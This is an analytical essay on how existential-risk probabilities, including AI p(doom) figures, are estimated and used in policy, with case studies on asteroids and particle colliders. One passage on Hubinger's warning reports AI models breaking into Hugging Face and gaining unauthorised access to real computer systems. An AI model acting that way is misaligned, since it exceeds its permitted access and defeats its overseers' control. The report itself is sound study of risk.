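The estimates may also be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also discourages very low estimates, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure of the probability does best by reporting the mean of her range, which can be well above the median. However, the mean is the right figure for making decisions. A minister who thinks that 0.1% and 2% are equally likely should act as if the risk were 1.05%.

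Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument, that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It must give reasons that citizens can examine, which a person offering odds on a horse race doesn't have to do. This duty is stronger when a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others. For example, a government that stopped companies from releasing AI models openly would have to tell the people who benefit from those models why they should give them up because of a speculative risk.

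The state's duty to explain doesn't obviously favour leaving AI unrestricted. People who think a company is endangering their lives can ask the state why it allows the company to continue, and reasonable people also reject the belief that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. A presumption in favour of freedom can support putting it there, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

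Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 preface is addressed to policymakers, who may assume that a percentage comes from a tested method. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they accept calculations of expected benefit for pandemics but reject them for existential risk from AI.

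### Words instead of numbers

A government that stops using numbers still has to estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares the risk with restrictions to the risk without them. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions raise it. Similarly, a minister who turns down the $100 billion measure from the earlier example is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, whether she calls it "serious" or "negligible".

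Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a word at least doesn't look like a measurement. They also point out that people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. But by giving a number, she revealed the disagreement. If she had said that the risk was small, many of those experts might have agreed.

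Analysts can also express a probability without false precision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability between 0 and 10%. Others give a range, such as 90% confidence that the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the US and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) gives both examples and warns that policymakers tend to take a wide range as a sign that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard think a range that reaches 7% is a reason to give the risk more attention.

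### What each method can support

Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reviewed the methods behind published estimates. They distinguish three uses for a probability. A government needs an accurate figure to compare costs with benefits. It may only need to know which risk is more likely when deciding which to tackle first. Groups that want to work together may only need a figure they can all accept for the time being.

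| Method | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past events | Frequencies of eruptions, impacts and laboratory accidents | Risks without precedent, or risks whose conditions have changed |
| Modelling causes | Finding the main causes and the places where a policy could intervene | A precise total, if the inputs are guesses |
| One expert's judgement | A quick provisional figure | Confidence that the expert is right |
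| Averaging a survey | A first ranking when little else is known | Removing biases that respondents share |
| Weighting experts by their answers to test questions | Forecasts similar to the test questions | Forecasts of extinction, which nobody can test |
| The Delphi method | A consensus with stated reasons | Proof that the consensus is true |
| Prediction markets | Forecasts of smaller disasters and near misses | Forecasts of extinction, since no winner could collect |
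| Superforecasting | Forecasts up to about a year ahead | Forecasts decades ahead |

Even the first method requires judgement. If a disaster has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no example, in which case an analyst who relies on them will underestimate the risk. Counting near misses can correct this, but someone has to decide which events qualify. Extinction risk is also hard to estimate from records because our history can't include any event that would have wiped out our ancestors.

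Models divide a catastrophe into steps. In a fault tree, an analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards, marking whether each event needs all of its causes or only one. Anthony Barrett and Baum built a fault tree for an AI catastrophe, in which six conditions must all hold for it to happen. Such a model can show which condition would be cheapest to prevent, even if nobody knows its exact probability. However, an analyst may leave out a cause, and can't use the model to estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. The chance of a wrong model also affects physicists' calculations of the danger from their experiments.

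Experts' figures need particular care because some experts chose theirs for another purpose. Rowe and Beard report that Martin Hellman deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war so that more people would take his estimate seriously. Nicholas Stern produced one of the most widely cited estimates of long-term extinction risk to set a discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. Neither figure was a best guess, so a reader who puts either into the break-even rule is misusing it.

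Surveys average out individual errors only if the errors are independent and respondents know something relevant. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks averaging just turns many baseless numbers into one. She quotes an admission from the report on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and Stewart, 2024), that the respondents did not seem to be accurate forecasters across the range of questions.

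Rowe and Beard recommend something like the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI over three rounds. They judged each risk more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. A structured method can improve the experts' answers, but these are not estimates of extinction, because a catastrophe, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

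### Why estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Estimates of extinction risk can differ by a factor of a million. The blogger titotal suggests several causes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

One problem with estimates of existential risk is that a guess can be extremely wrong and still sound reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about Tanzania still knows that its population is between ten thousand and about a billion, but everyday experience sets no such lower limit on the probability of an event that has never happened. One in a thousand and one in a billion can both seem plausible.

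The wording of a question can also change the answer enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 US college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of these two medians is wrong by a factor of more than 800. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Specialists who have thought about the question for years may be harder to sway than the public, but surveys of specialists usually ask for percentages too.

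People also treat knowing little about an event as a reason to think it fairly likely. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes puts the chance of a huge Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years at 5%, because 1% would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his guess is about 700 times too high.

Breaking the event into steps can produce the opposite error. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He identified six stages and multiplied a 50% chance of surviving each, which gives 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than he looked and has a better chance in the next. Multiplying also magnifies small disagreements about each step. If one person gives each of six steps a 50% chance and another gives each 20%, their final estimates are 1.6% and 0.0064%,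 a factor of 244 apart.

Agreement isn't always reassuring either, because estimates could converge without anyone having learned anything about the risk. If a well-known researcher says 5%, others may adopt figures near 5%, and newcomers may then take the cluster as a consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar in forecasting tournaments, where participants can start from the medians published after the previous tournament.

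These explanations make a wide spread unsurprising, and titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than inform them. But some of the errors raise estimates and others lower them, so the explanations don't show whether the typical estimate is too high or too low.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested whether argument could narrow the spread of estimates. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in fields related to existential risk, and who took part from June to October. The institute offered them money for persuading one another. Since nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, it also rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. In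 some tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method has worked as well as ordinary scoring. It depends on people getting closer to the truth when they think harder, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt for AI.

The following table shows the final estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
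| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert put this risk about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. For extinction from any cause, the gap between specialists and superforecasters was sixfold. The estimate of an expert at the 75th percentile was at least a hundred times that of a superforecaster at the 25th.

Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money, according to the institute's report. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's second attempt, in April and May 2023, with two groups that disagreed strongly: 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the groups' disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI, which supports their view that the evidence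 is too weak to move people far from where they started.

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions, whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall, and participants' accuracy was not clearly related to their estimates of extinction risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025.

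These scores weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who insisted on using the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters'. They based it on earlier research in which domain experts forecast worse, but on these questions the experts did no worse. AI's unexpectedly fast progress gives some reason to raise the lower estimates, since forecasters generally expect faster progress to bring more danger. But someone who misjudges when AI will master mathematics could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

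### Testing forecasts on smaller disasters

Scoring forecasters on nearer events helps in judging their estimates of a distant one only if the events are related. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will cause some large accident by 2035 and a sceptic gives 5%. If the accident happens, the odds in favour of the worried forecaster's view should be multiplied by 12. If both had said 60%, the accident would give us no reason to believe one over the other.

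Forecasters who disagree about extinction sometimes agree about smaller disasters. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public gave 35%. Such a disaster would count against the public's forecast, but it would hardly help anyone choose between experts and superforecasters. Its timing wouldn't help much either, since both groups gave even odds that it would come by 2035 if it came at all.

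In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project Tetlock has joined, AI systems forecast smaller disasters as well as the loss of a tenth of humanity. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that these systems put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. They put the chance of one caused by AI at under 5%, which is less than three-fifths of the total risk.

Researchers can ask AI systems far more questions than a panel of people. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes software that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and determined the answers several months later. More capable models scored better. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.179 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The software determined about 95% of the answers correctly.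 That is accurate enough for ordinary questions but not for testing forecasts of rare events, because the wrong answers could outnumber the events.

Someone also has to decide which losses AI caused. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), which covers a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, explains that insurers may record such losses as cybercrime or product liability. In some cases, something else fails first, and a company's dependence on AI slows its recovery. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, but these counts don't show how much of each loss AI caused.

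Even perfect records of small losses might be a poor guide to large ones. In an example from titotal, researchers collected data on over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period and found that attacks became rarer in a regular pattern as the death toll rose. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude of death toll, and the calculation extends them by another seven. The pattern's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of more than ten billion. For AI, there are fewer deaths to work from, and the systems people fear don't exist yet.

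The AI forecasts may not be independent either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' estimate was 10%, and longer reasoning barely changed it. The models may have learned such figures from people's writing. The Outlook's much lower forecasts don't contradict this result, because they concern a different event with a deadline. But neither result is a check on human judgement if the systems mostly repeat it.

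The Outlook is still useful because people can check its forecasts of billion-pound losses. If such losses happen much sooner or more often than forecast, people will have a reason to distrust its low figures for larger disasters. A long period without such losses would be weaker evidence of safety, because the most dangerous systems might not have arrived yet.

### When a low threshold is enough

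A government may not need a reliable estimate if it only has to know that the risk exceeds some low figure. In discussing cooperation, Rowe and Beard similarly note that people who disagree about a probability may still agree on an upper or lower bound, which can be enough to settle whether the risk matters.

This is a good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor when the measure is cheap. The hypothetical $100 billion measure had a break-even risk of 0.2%. If it cost $1 billion and worked equally well, the break-even risk would be 0.002%, and most tournament participants would support it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, so the break-even risk for those policies is about zero.

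The reply fails when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. At $100 billion, the measure is worth buying on the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% but not on the 25th-percentile estimate. The long halt to AI development, which breaks even at a 10% risk, is worth its cost on the 75th-percentile AI expert's estimate but not on the median expert's. Telling these experts that the risk only has to exceed 10% doesn't help, because they disagree about whether it does.

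The threshold also applies to the baseline risk, which is the risk if nothing is done. The tournament's figures include whatever precautions participants expected, so the baseline risk could be higher. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that AI has a clear baseline. Doing nothing about an asteroid means letting it hit, but companies try to make their AI systems controllable as part of making a good product, so it is hard to say what doing nothing about AI would mean.

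A minister facing a split could weigh the estimates by how much she trusts each group. Suppose a measure breaks even at 1%, and she treats the two medians, 3% and 0.38%, as baseline risks. If she gives the AI experts a weight *w* and the superforecasters the rest, she should buy the measure if

3*w* + 0.38(1 − *w*) > 1

which requires *w* to be more than about 24%. She doesn't have to decide which group is right, only whether the experts deserve about a quarter of her trust. Their equal scores on short-term questions make that seem reasonable, but those questions were not about extinction. If she buys the measure, she will have to explain that choice to the people who pay for it, and a citizen who trusts only the superforecasters could reasonably reject her explanation.

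## Whether past estimates led to lower risk

The US asteroid programme comes closest to showing that an estimate can lead people to reduce a risk. Before a particle collider opened on Long Island, physicists' estimates mainly helped officials justify going ahead. For AI, it is hard to trace any particular safeguard to an estimate.

### Asteroids

In 1990 the US Congress asked NASA to work out how to find more of the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit. A NASA workshop led by the astronomer David Morrison responded in 1992 with *The Spaceguard Survey*, which argued that most of the danger came from objects more than about a kilometre wide, because those could cause a worldwide disaster. In 1994, Morrison and Clark Chapman estimated in *Nature* that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that an object about two kilometres wide would hit Earth within a century and kill a large share of humanity.

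These estimates helped set NASA's 1998 goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. NASA spent roughly $4 million a year on the search over the next decade, and announced in 2011 that astronomers had reached the goal.

Congress had other reasons to act. In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark scars, the largest about as wide as Earth. That sight may have persuaded more politicians than a probability of 1 in 10,000 did. But the workshop's calculations, unlike the impacts, gave NASA guidance on what size of asteroid to look for.

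The survey lowered the estimated risk but did not change the path of any asteroid. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hits Earth in an average century at 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids, and none of them is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the 5% they have not found, so Ord's estimate for the next century is 1 in 120,000. If one of the known asteroids had been heading for Earth, the survey would have raised the estimate almost to certainty.

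An asteroid survey can reduce the chance of an impact only if people can deflect the asteroids it finds. Suppose the chance of an impact is 1 in 6,000, telescopes would find 95% of incoming asteroids in time, and half of deflection attempts would succeed. The survey and deflection together would then prevent 47.5% of impacts, a risk reduction of about 1 in 12,600. If people could not deflect the asteroid, a warning would give them time to store food or evacuate but would not prevent the impact.

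NASA tested asteroid deflection in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's 11-hour-55-minute orbit by about 33 minutes, well above the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The mission cost about $325 million. Neither asteroid threatened Earth, so the test removed no hazard, but it gave people a reason to think a future deflection would work. It is weaker evidence about asteroids that could threaten civilisation, since one a kilometre wide would have about 240 times the volume of Dimorphos.

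In 2005 Congress set a second goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By that deadline, astronomers had found fewer than half of them. In 2022 NASA committed about $1.2 billion to an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to be ready for launch by June 2028. A 140-metre asteroid could devastate a region but would not threaten humanity's survival. Most of the money has therefore gone towards finding smaller asteroids, after the cheap survey had resolved most of the uncertainty about the large ones.

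### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to open a collider that would smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how the public came to worry about it. A reader asked Scientific American whether the collider might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another speculative possibility, a particle called a strangelet. In the worst case, a negatively charged strangelet would fuse with ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

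Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to assess the danger, and three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote a separate paper. The Brookhaven panel thought theory alone firmly excluded a catastrophe. Both groups also looked for evidence in nature. Fast-moving particles called cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions similar to those planned at Brookhaven. If such collisions often produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist, so its survival sets an upper limit on the risk from the collider. The CERN theorists based their limits on the rate at which stars explode.

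In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) objected that these bounds were far too high to be reassuring by themselves. He multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the expected number of deaths if the risk were that high.

| Bound for ten years of operation | Highest probability allowed | Expected deaths at that probability |
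|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN theorists, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven panel, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent's argument has three steps:

1. A bound is reassuring by itself only if we would go ahead knowing that the risk was as high as the bound.
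2. People are averse to risk, so a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.
3. No government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public.

The CERN bound is therefore not enough to justify the experiment, although it might contribute to a case that also relied on theory. Kent stresses that a bound is not an estimate of the true risk, which could be zero and is zero if current theory is correct.

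The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but the break-even rule uses the same multiplication, as does any comparison of a small chance of disaster with a cost. The third step is easier to question, because governments do approve projects that they expect to kill people, such as new roads. But most people can see what they gain from a road, and might be less willing to accept 120 deaths for a better understanding of nuclear matter.

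Kent also found errors in how the physicists had interpreted their bounds. The CERN theorists wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million for the planned ten years. Over a period 50 million times longer, that bound allowed one expected catastrophe, which means a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

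Even the Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The panel's bounds correspond to cosmic rays producing, on average, one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's history. At that rate the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. Bounds with 95% confidence would have been about three times as high.

### How low a collider risk should be

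Kent thought it extraordinary that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how unlikely a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead. But the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, would have cancelled the first bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million. According to Buck, Compton said the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that might have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high.

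Kent tried to derive a limit on extinction risk from British rules on nuclear waste. As he read them, the rules did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Six billion people is about a billion times as many, so a consistent policy would require a risk of extinction below 1 in 10^15 per year. If future generations also count, and humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years, the limit falls to about 1 in 10^22.

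No one could show by calculation alone that a risk was that low, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far greater. Kent considered the objection that such strict limits would make progress impossible, and replied that physicists could at least have lowered their bounds by doing more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, before running the collider in full. He also accepted that a cost-benefit analysis might justify a higher risk, since physics might lead to discoveries that save many lives. But the laboratory had argued that the risk was negligible, not that the benefits justified it.

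Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a different standard, under which an experiment is acceptable if its risk is well below the risk from asteroids. An asteroid ten kilometres wide has about a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting Earth in any year and might well wipe out humanity. Kent objected that a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that natural causes kill many more. Astronomers were also looking for ways to reduce the asteroid risk, so people did not simply have to accept it.

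### What the laboratories and courts did with the numbers

After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions and said it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. By then, the first version of its report had helped the collider win approval. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek approval again based on the revised report. In April 2003, with the collider already running, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original.

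The numbers therefore led to no extra precaution that Kent could identify. They were more useful for calming the public. Johnson reports that press interest faded once the two safety papers had circulated. If theory was right, there was no risk to lower, and the only loss was some public trust. But officials had no good way to know that the bounds supported their decision, because the people explaining the bounds had misunderstood them.

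A few years later, people raised similar fears about CERN's Large Hadron Collider, mainly about black holes. Opponents went to court in several countries, but by late 2009 no court had ruled on whether the machine was dangerous. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has legal immunity there. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to order a halt, without giving reasons. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor found that her court lacked jurisdiction, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

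Even a court with jurisdiction would have struggled to use the numbers. Under one American test, a judge can halt an activity before trial if the plaintiff raises serious questions and would suffer far more from a wrong decision than the defendant would. The destruction of the Earth easily meets the second condition. Whether the questions are serious depends on physics that few judges could follow, and most of the available experts either had careers in the field or feared that the activity would kill them.

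Judges might also refuse to weigh probabilities at all. In 1946 an American appeals court considered whether a coal mine could cause a landslide onto a railway. It accepted that a fatal accident was unlikely, but held that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". If judges applied that principle literally to colliders, any non-zero estimate would be a reason to stop.

John Ellis, a CERN physicist, told colleagues in 2008 that the best way to end the argument over the Large Hadron Collider's safety was to get the collider working. Johnson points out that switching it on without incident would prove little, because in the feared scenario a microscopic black hole could grow inside the Earth for a long time before anyone noticed.

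### Hubinger's warning about AI

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was right and estimated the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quotes Hubinger as adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's. Hubinger later said that the risk from today's models was low.

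Hubinger's estimate made headlines, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Shendruk quoted him correctly but then described the estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years before the deadline he gave. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* described the admission that there was no sufficient plan, which involves no probability, as the most alarming part of his post.

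The official response in this coverage came from a British Cabinet Office spokesperson, who told CBS News that the UK's AI Security Institute was still working with AI companies and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’*. That work was already under way. The spokesperson may also have been responding to Anthropic rather than to Hubinger's figure, because the company had recently disclosed that it had not given its latest model to safety testers outside the US, including the institute.

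Several security incidents that summer also make it hard to credit the number with any change in policy. In July an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions. Anthropic also froze and overhauled some of its training environments. It took this precaution because it found that its checks could not keep up with the rate at which it was creating new environments.

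Coxon thought that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face breach had made agreements between American AI companies more realistic. Politicians had also been discussing extinction from AI for years. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

We would need to know what would have happened if Hubinger had called the danger "serious" instead to measure what his number added. Coxon's announcement is a partial comparison, because it gave no probability and still received wide coverage. But the two posts appeared within hours of each other and journalists reported them together, so their effects can't be separated. A month is also a short time for new laws or changes in how companies work to appear. The number may have helped keep the warning in the news, but there is no good evidence that it has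 lowered the risk.

### Whether warnings move people to act

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effect of events, but so far they have mostly measured what people believe or what they say persuades them.

At the Harvard event in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after hearing Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their mean estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The mean rose most, by 12 percentage points, among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose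 from 73% to 85%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had no control group, and Soares was one of its two authors. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard an argument for them. The audience heard an hour of argument and discussion, so the results don't show the effect of hearing a probability alone. Nobody recorded whether anyone later wrote to a politician, gave money or changed jobs.

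Larger experiments have tested whether warnings about extinction make people worry less about the damage AI is already doing. Shendruk thinks they do, and the editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Some presented AI as a catastrophic threat, some described its immediate harms and others its benefits. People were much more worried about the immediate harms than about extinction, and reading about catastrophe did not make them worry less about those harms.

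This is good evidence against one form of the distraction argument. The participants came from the US and the UK, according to DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation initiative, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance. But the experiments measured concern, and people can stay concerned about two problems but have time to campaign on only one. They also didn't test Harford's complaint that talk of AI doom draws attention away from nuclear war and pandemics.

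In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying action. They want the public to press for AI regulation and asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average.

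Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last, and were the worst or second-worst for most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, so people were not simply avoiding large disasters. Trippenbach and colleagues think people respond better to dangers they can connect with their own lives, and that reminders of death make them defensive.

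The method makes people choose between messages, so it ranks them without measuring how well any of them works. Even the message that came first might persuade very few people to sign a petition. The focus groups give a reason to doubt the winner, because people worried about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, and they rarely connected the worry with political action.

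None of these studies isolates the effect of stating a probability. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same warning, including a 10% probability in only one group's version, and counting how many people in each group sign a petition or donate money. They could also vary the number to see whether 10% moves people to act more than 1% does, or makes them give up.

Even if concrete messages bring more people into politics, the policies those people demand may not reduce the risk of extinction. A law that keeps children away from chatbots could be worth having without helping to control a superintelligent system. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that public pressure over everyday harms will make AI a more important political issue and lead to wider safeguards. That could happen, but their survey tested only whether people find the messages compelling.

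## What reducing the risk costs

The price of risk reduction is the cost of a measure divided by the number of percentage points it takes off the risk. The hypothetical $100 billion safety measure removed 5% of the baseline risk. If that baseline is 2%, the measure removes 0.1 points, at a price of $1 trillion per point. Someone who estimates the baseline at 17% would expect it to remove 0.85 points, at about $118 billion per point. People who estimate a higher risk therefore calculate a lower price per point, even if they agree with others about the measure's total cost and the share of the risk it removes.

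Economists can often use records to calculate the cost of reducing ordinary dangers. American car buyers spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics, and airbags save about 5,000 lives a year, or one life per $1.2 million. Economists can't calculate the cost of preventing extinction this way because nobody can count the extinctions avoided.

Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 chance in 10,000, would prevent 800,000 deaths on average. This counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, not future generations. At the airbag price per death prevented, the reduction would cost about $1 trillion.

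### Average and marginal price

A government should normally buy the cheapest risk reduction first, so the price per point usually rises as it buys more. Suppose one measure removes one point of risk for $10 billion and a second removes a tenth of a point for $100 billion. Together they cost an average of $100 billion per point, but the marginal price, which is the price of the next reduction, is $1 trillion per point for the second measure. If citizens would pay up to $300 billion per point, the government should buy only the first measure, even though the average price of the two is below that limit.

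Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, put total spending on the asteroid search at about $600 million. On his figures, the search cut the estimated chance of an impact in the next century by an asteroid one to ten kilometres wide from about 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) to 1 in 120,000 (0.0008%). That is about $310 million per 0.01 percentage points. Newberry assumes that tracking the remaining asteroids would cost another $1.2 billion. Even if this removed all the remaining risk, it would cost about $14 billion per 0.01 percentage points, or 46 times as much.

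The next step would cost about $1.5 million per life saved if a warning gives people only a 1 in 20 chance of averting the damage, as Newberry assumed in calculating his figure of $31,600. He put the next step at $75,000, only about twice as much, because he left that factor out.

These are prices for lowering the estimated chance of a global catastrophe, not of extinction. The difference between the two steps may also be larger than 46-fold. Newberry cites an estimate that the search had cost only about $70 million by 2013, when astronomers had found most of the large asteroids, though he warns that the figure may leave out some costs.

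The cost of each further reduction in risk doesn't always rise from the first dollar spent. An asteroid survey and a deflection system are each of little use without the other, so a government has to judge their combined cost.

### Published estimates in one unit

The widest published range comes from AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016), which puts the cost of cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points at between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year from 2015 to 2100. Its author, Michael Wulfsohn, wanted to know what it would cost to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI, but used asteroids and climate change as stand-ins because cost figures existed for them.

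For asteroids, Wulfsohn started from a 2010 report that put the cost of a search and a deflection test at $250 million a year. He assumed that this spending would continue until 2100 and prevent half of all extinction-level impacts. The yearly chance of such an impact is about 1 in 100 million, so the programme would lower the risk of extinction by 2100 by 0.000043 percentage points. He then scaled the cost up to a reduction of 0.01 points, which gives $58 billion a year. But the entire risk of extinction by asteroid is less than a hundredth of 0.01 points, so asteroid defence could not achieve that reduction at any price. The $58 billion figure is useful only for comparing asteroid defence with other measures.

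For climate change, he used the cost of holding greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 700, about 1–2% of world output. He also considered geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to cool the planet, at $1–10 billion a year. He assumed that either would reduce extinction risk by 0.0088 points. The ends of his range therefore come from the cheapest geoengineering and the most expensive emission cuts.

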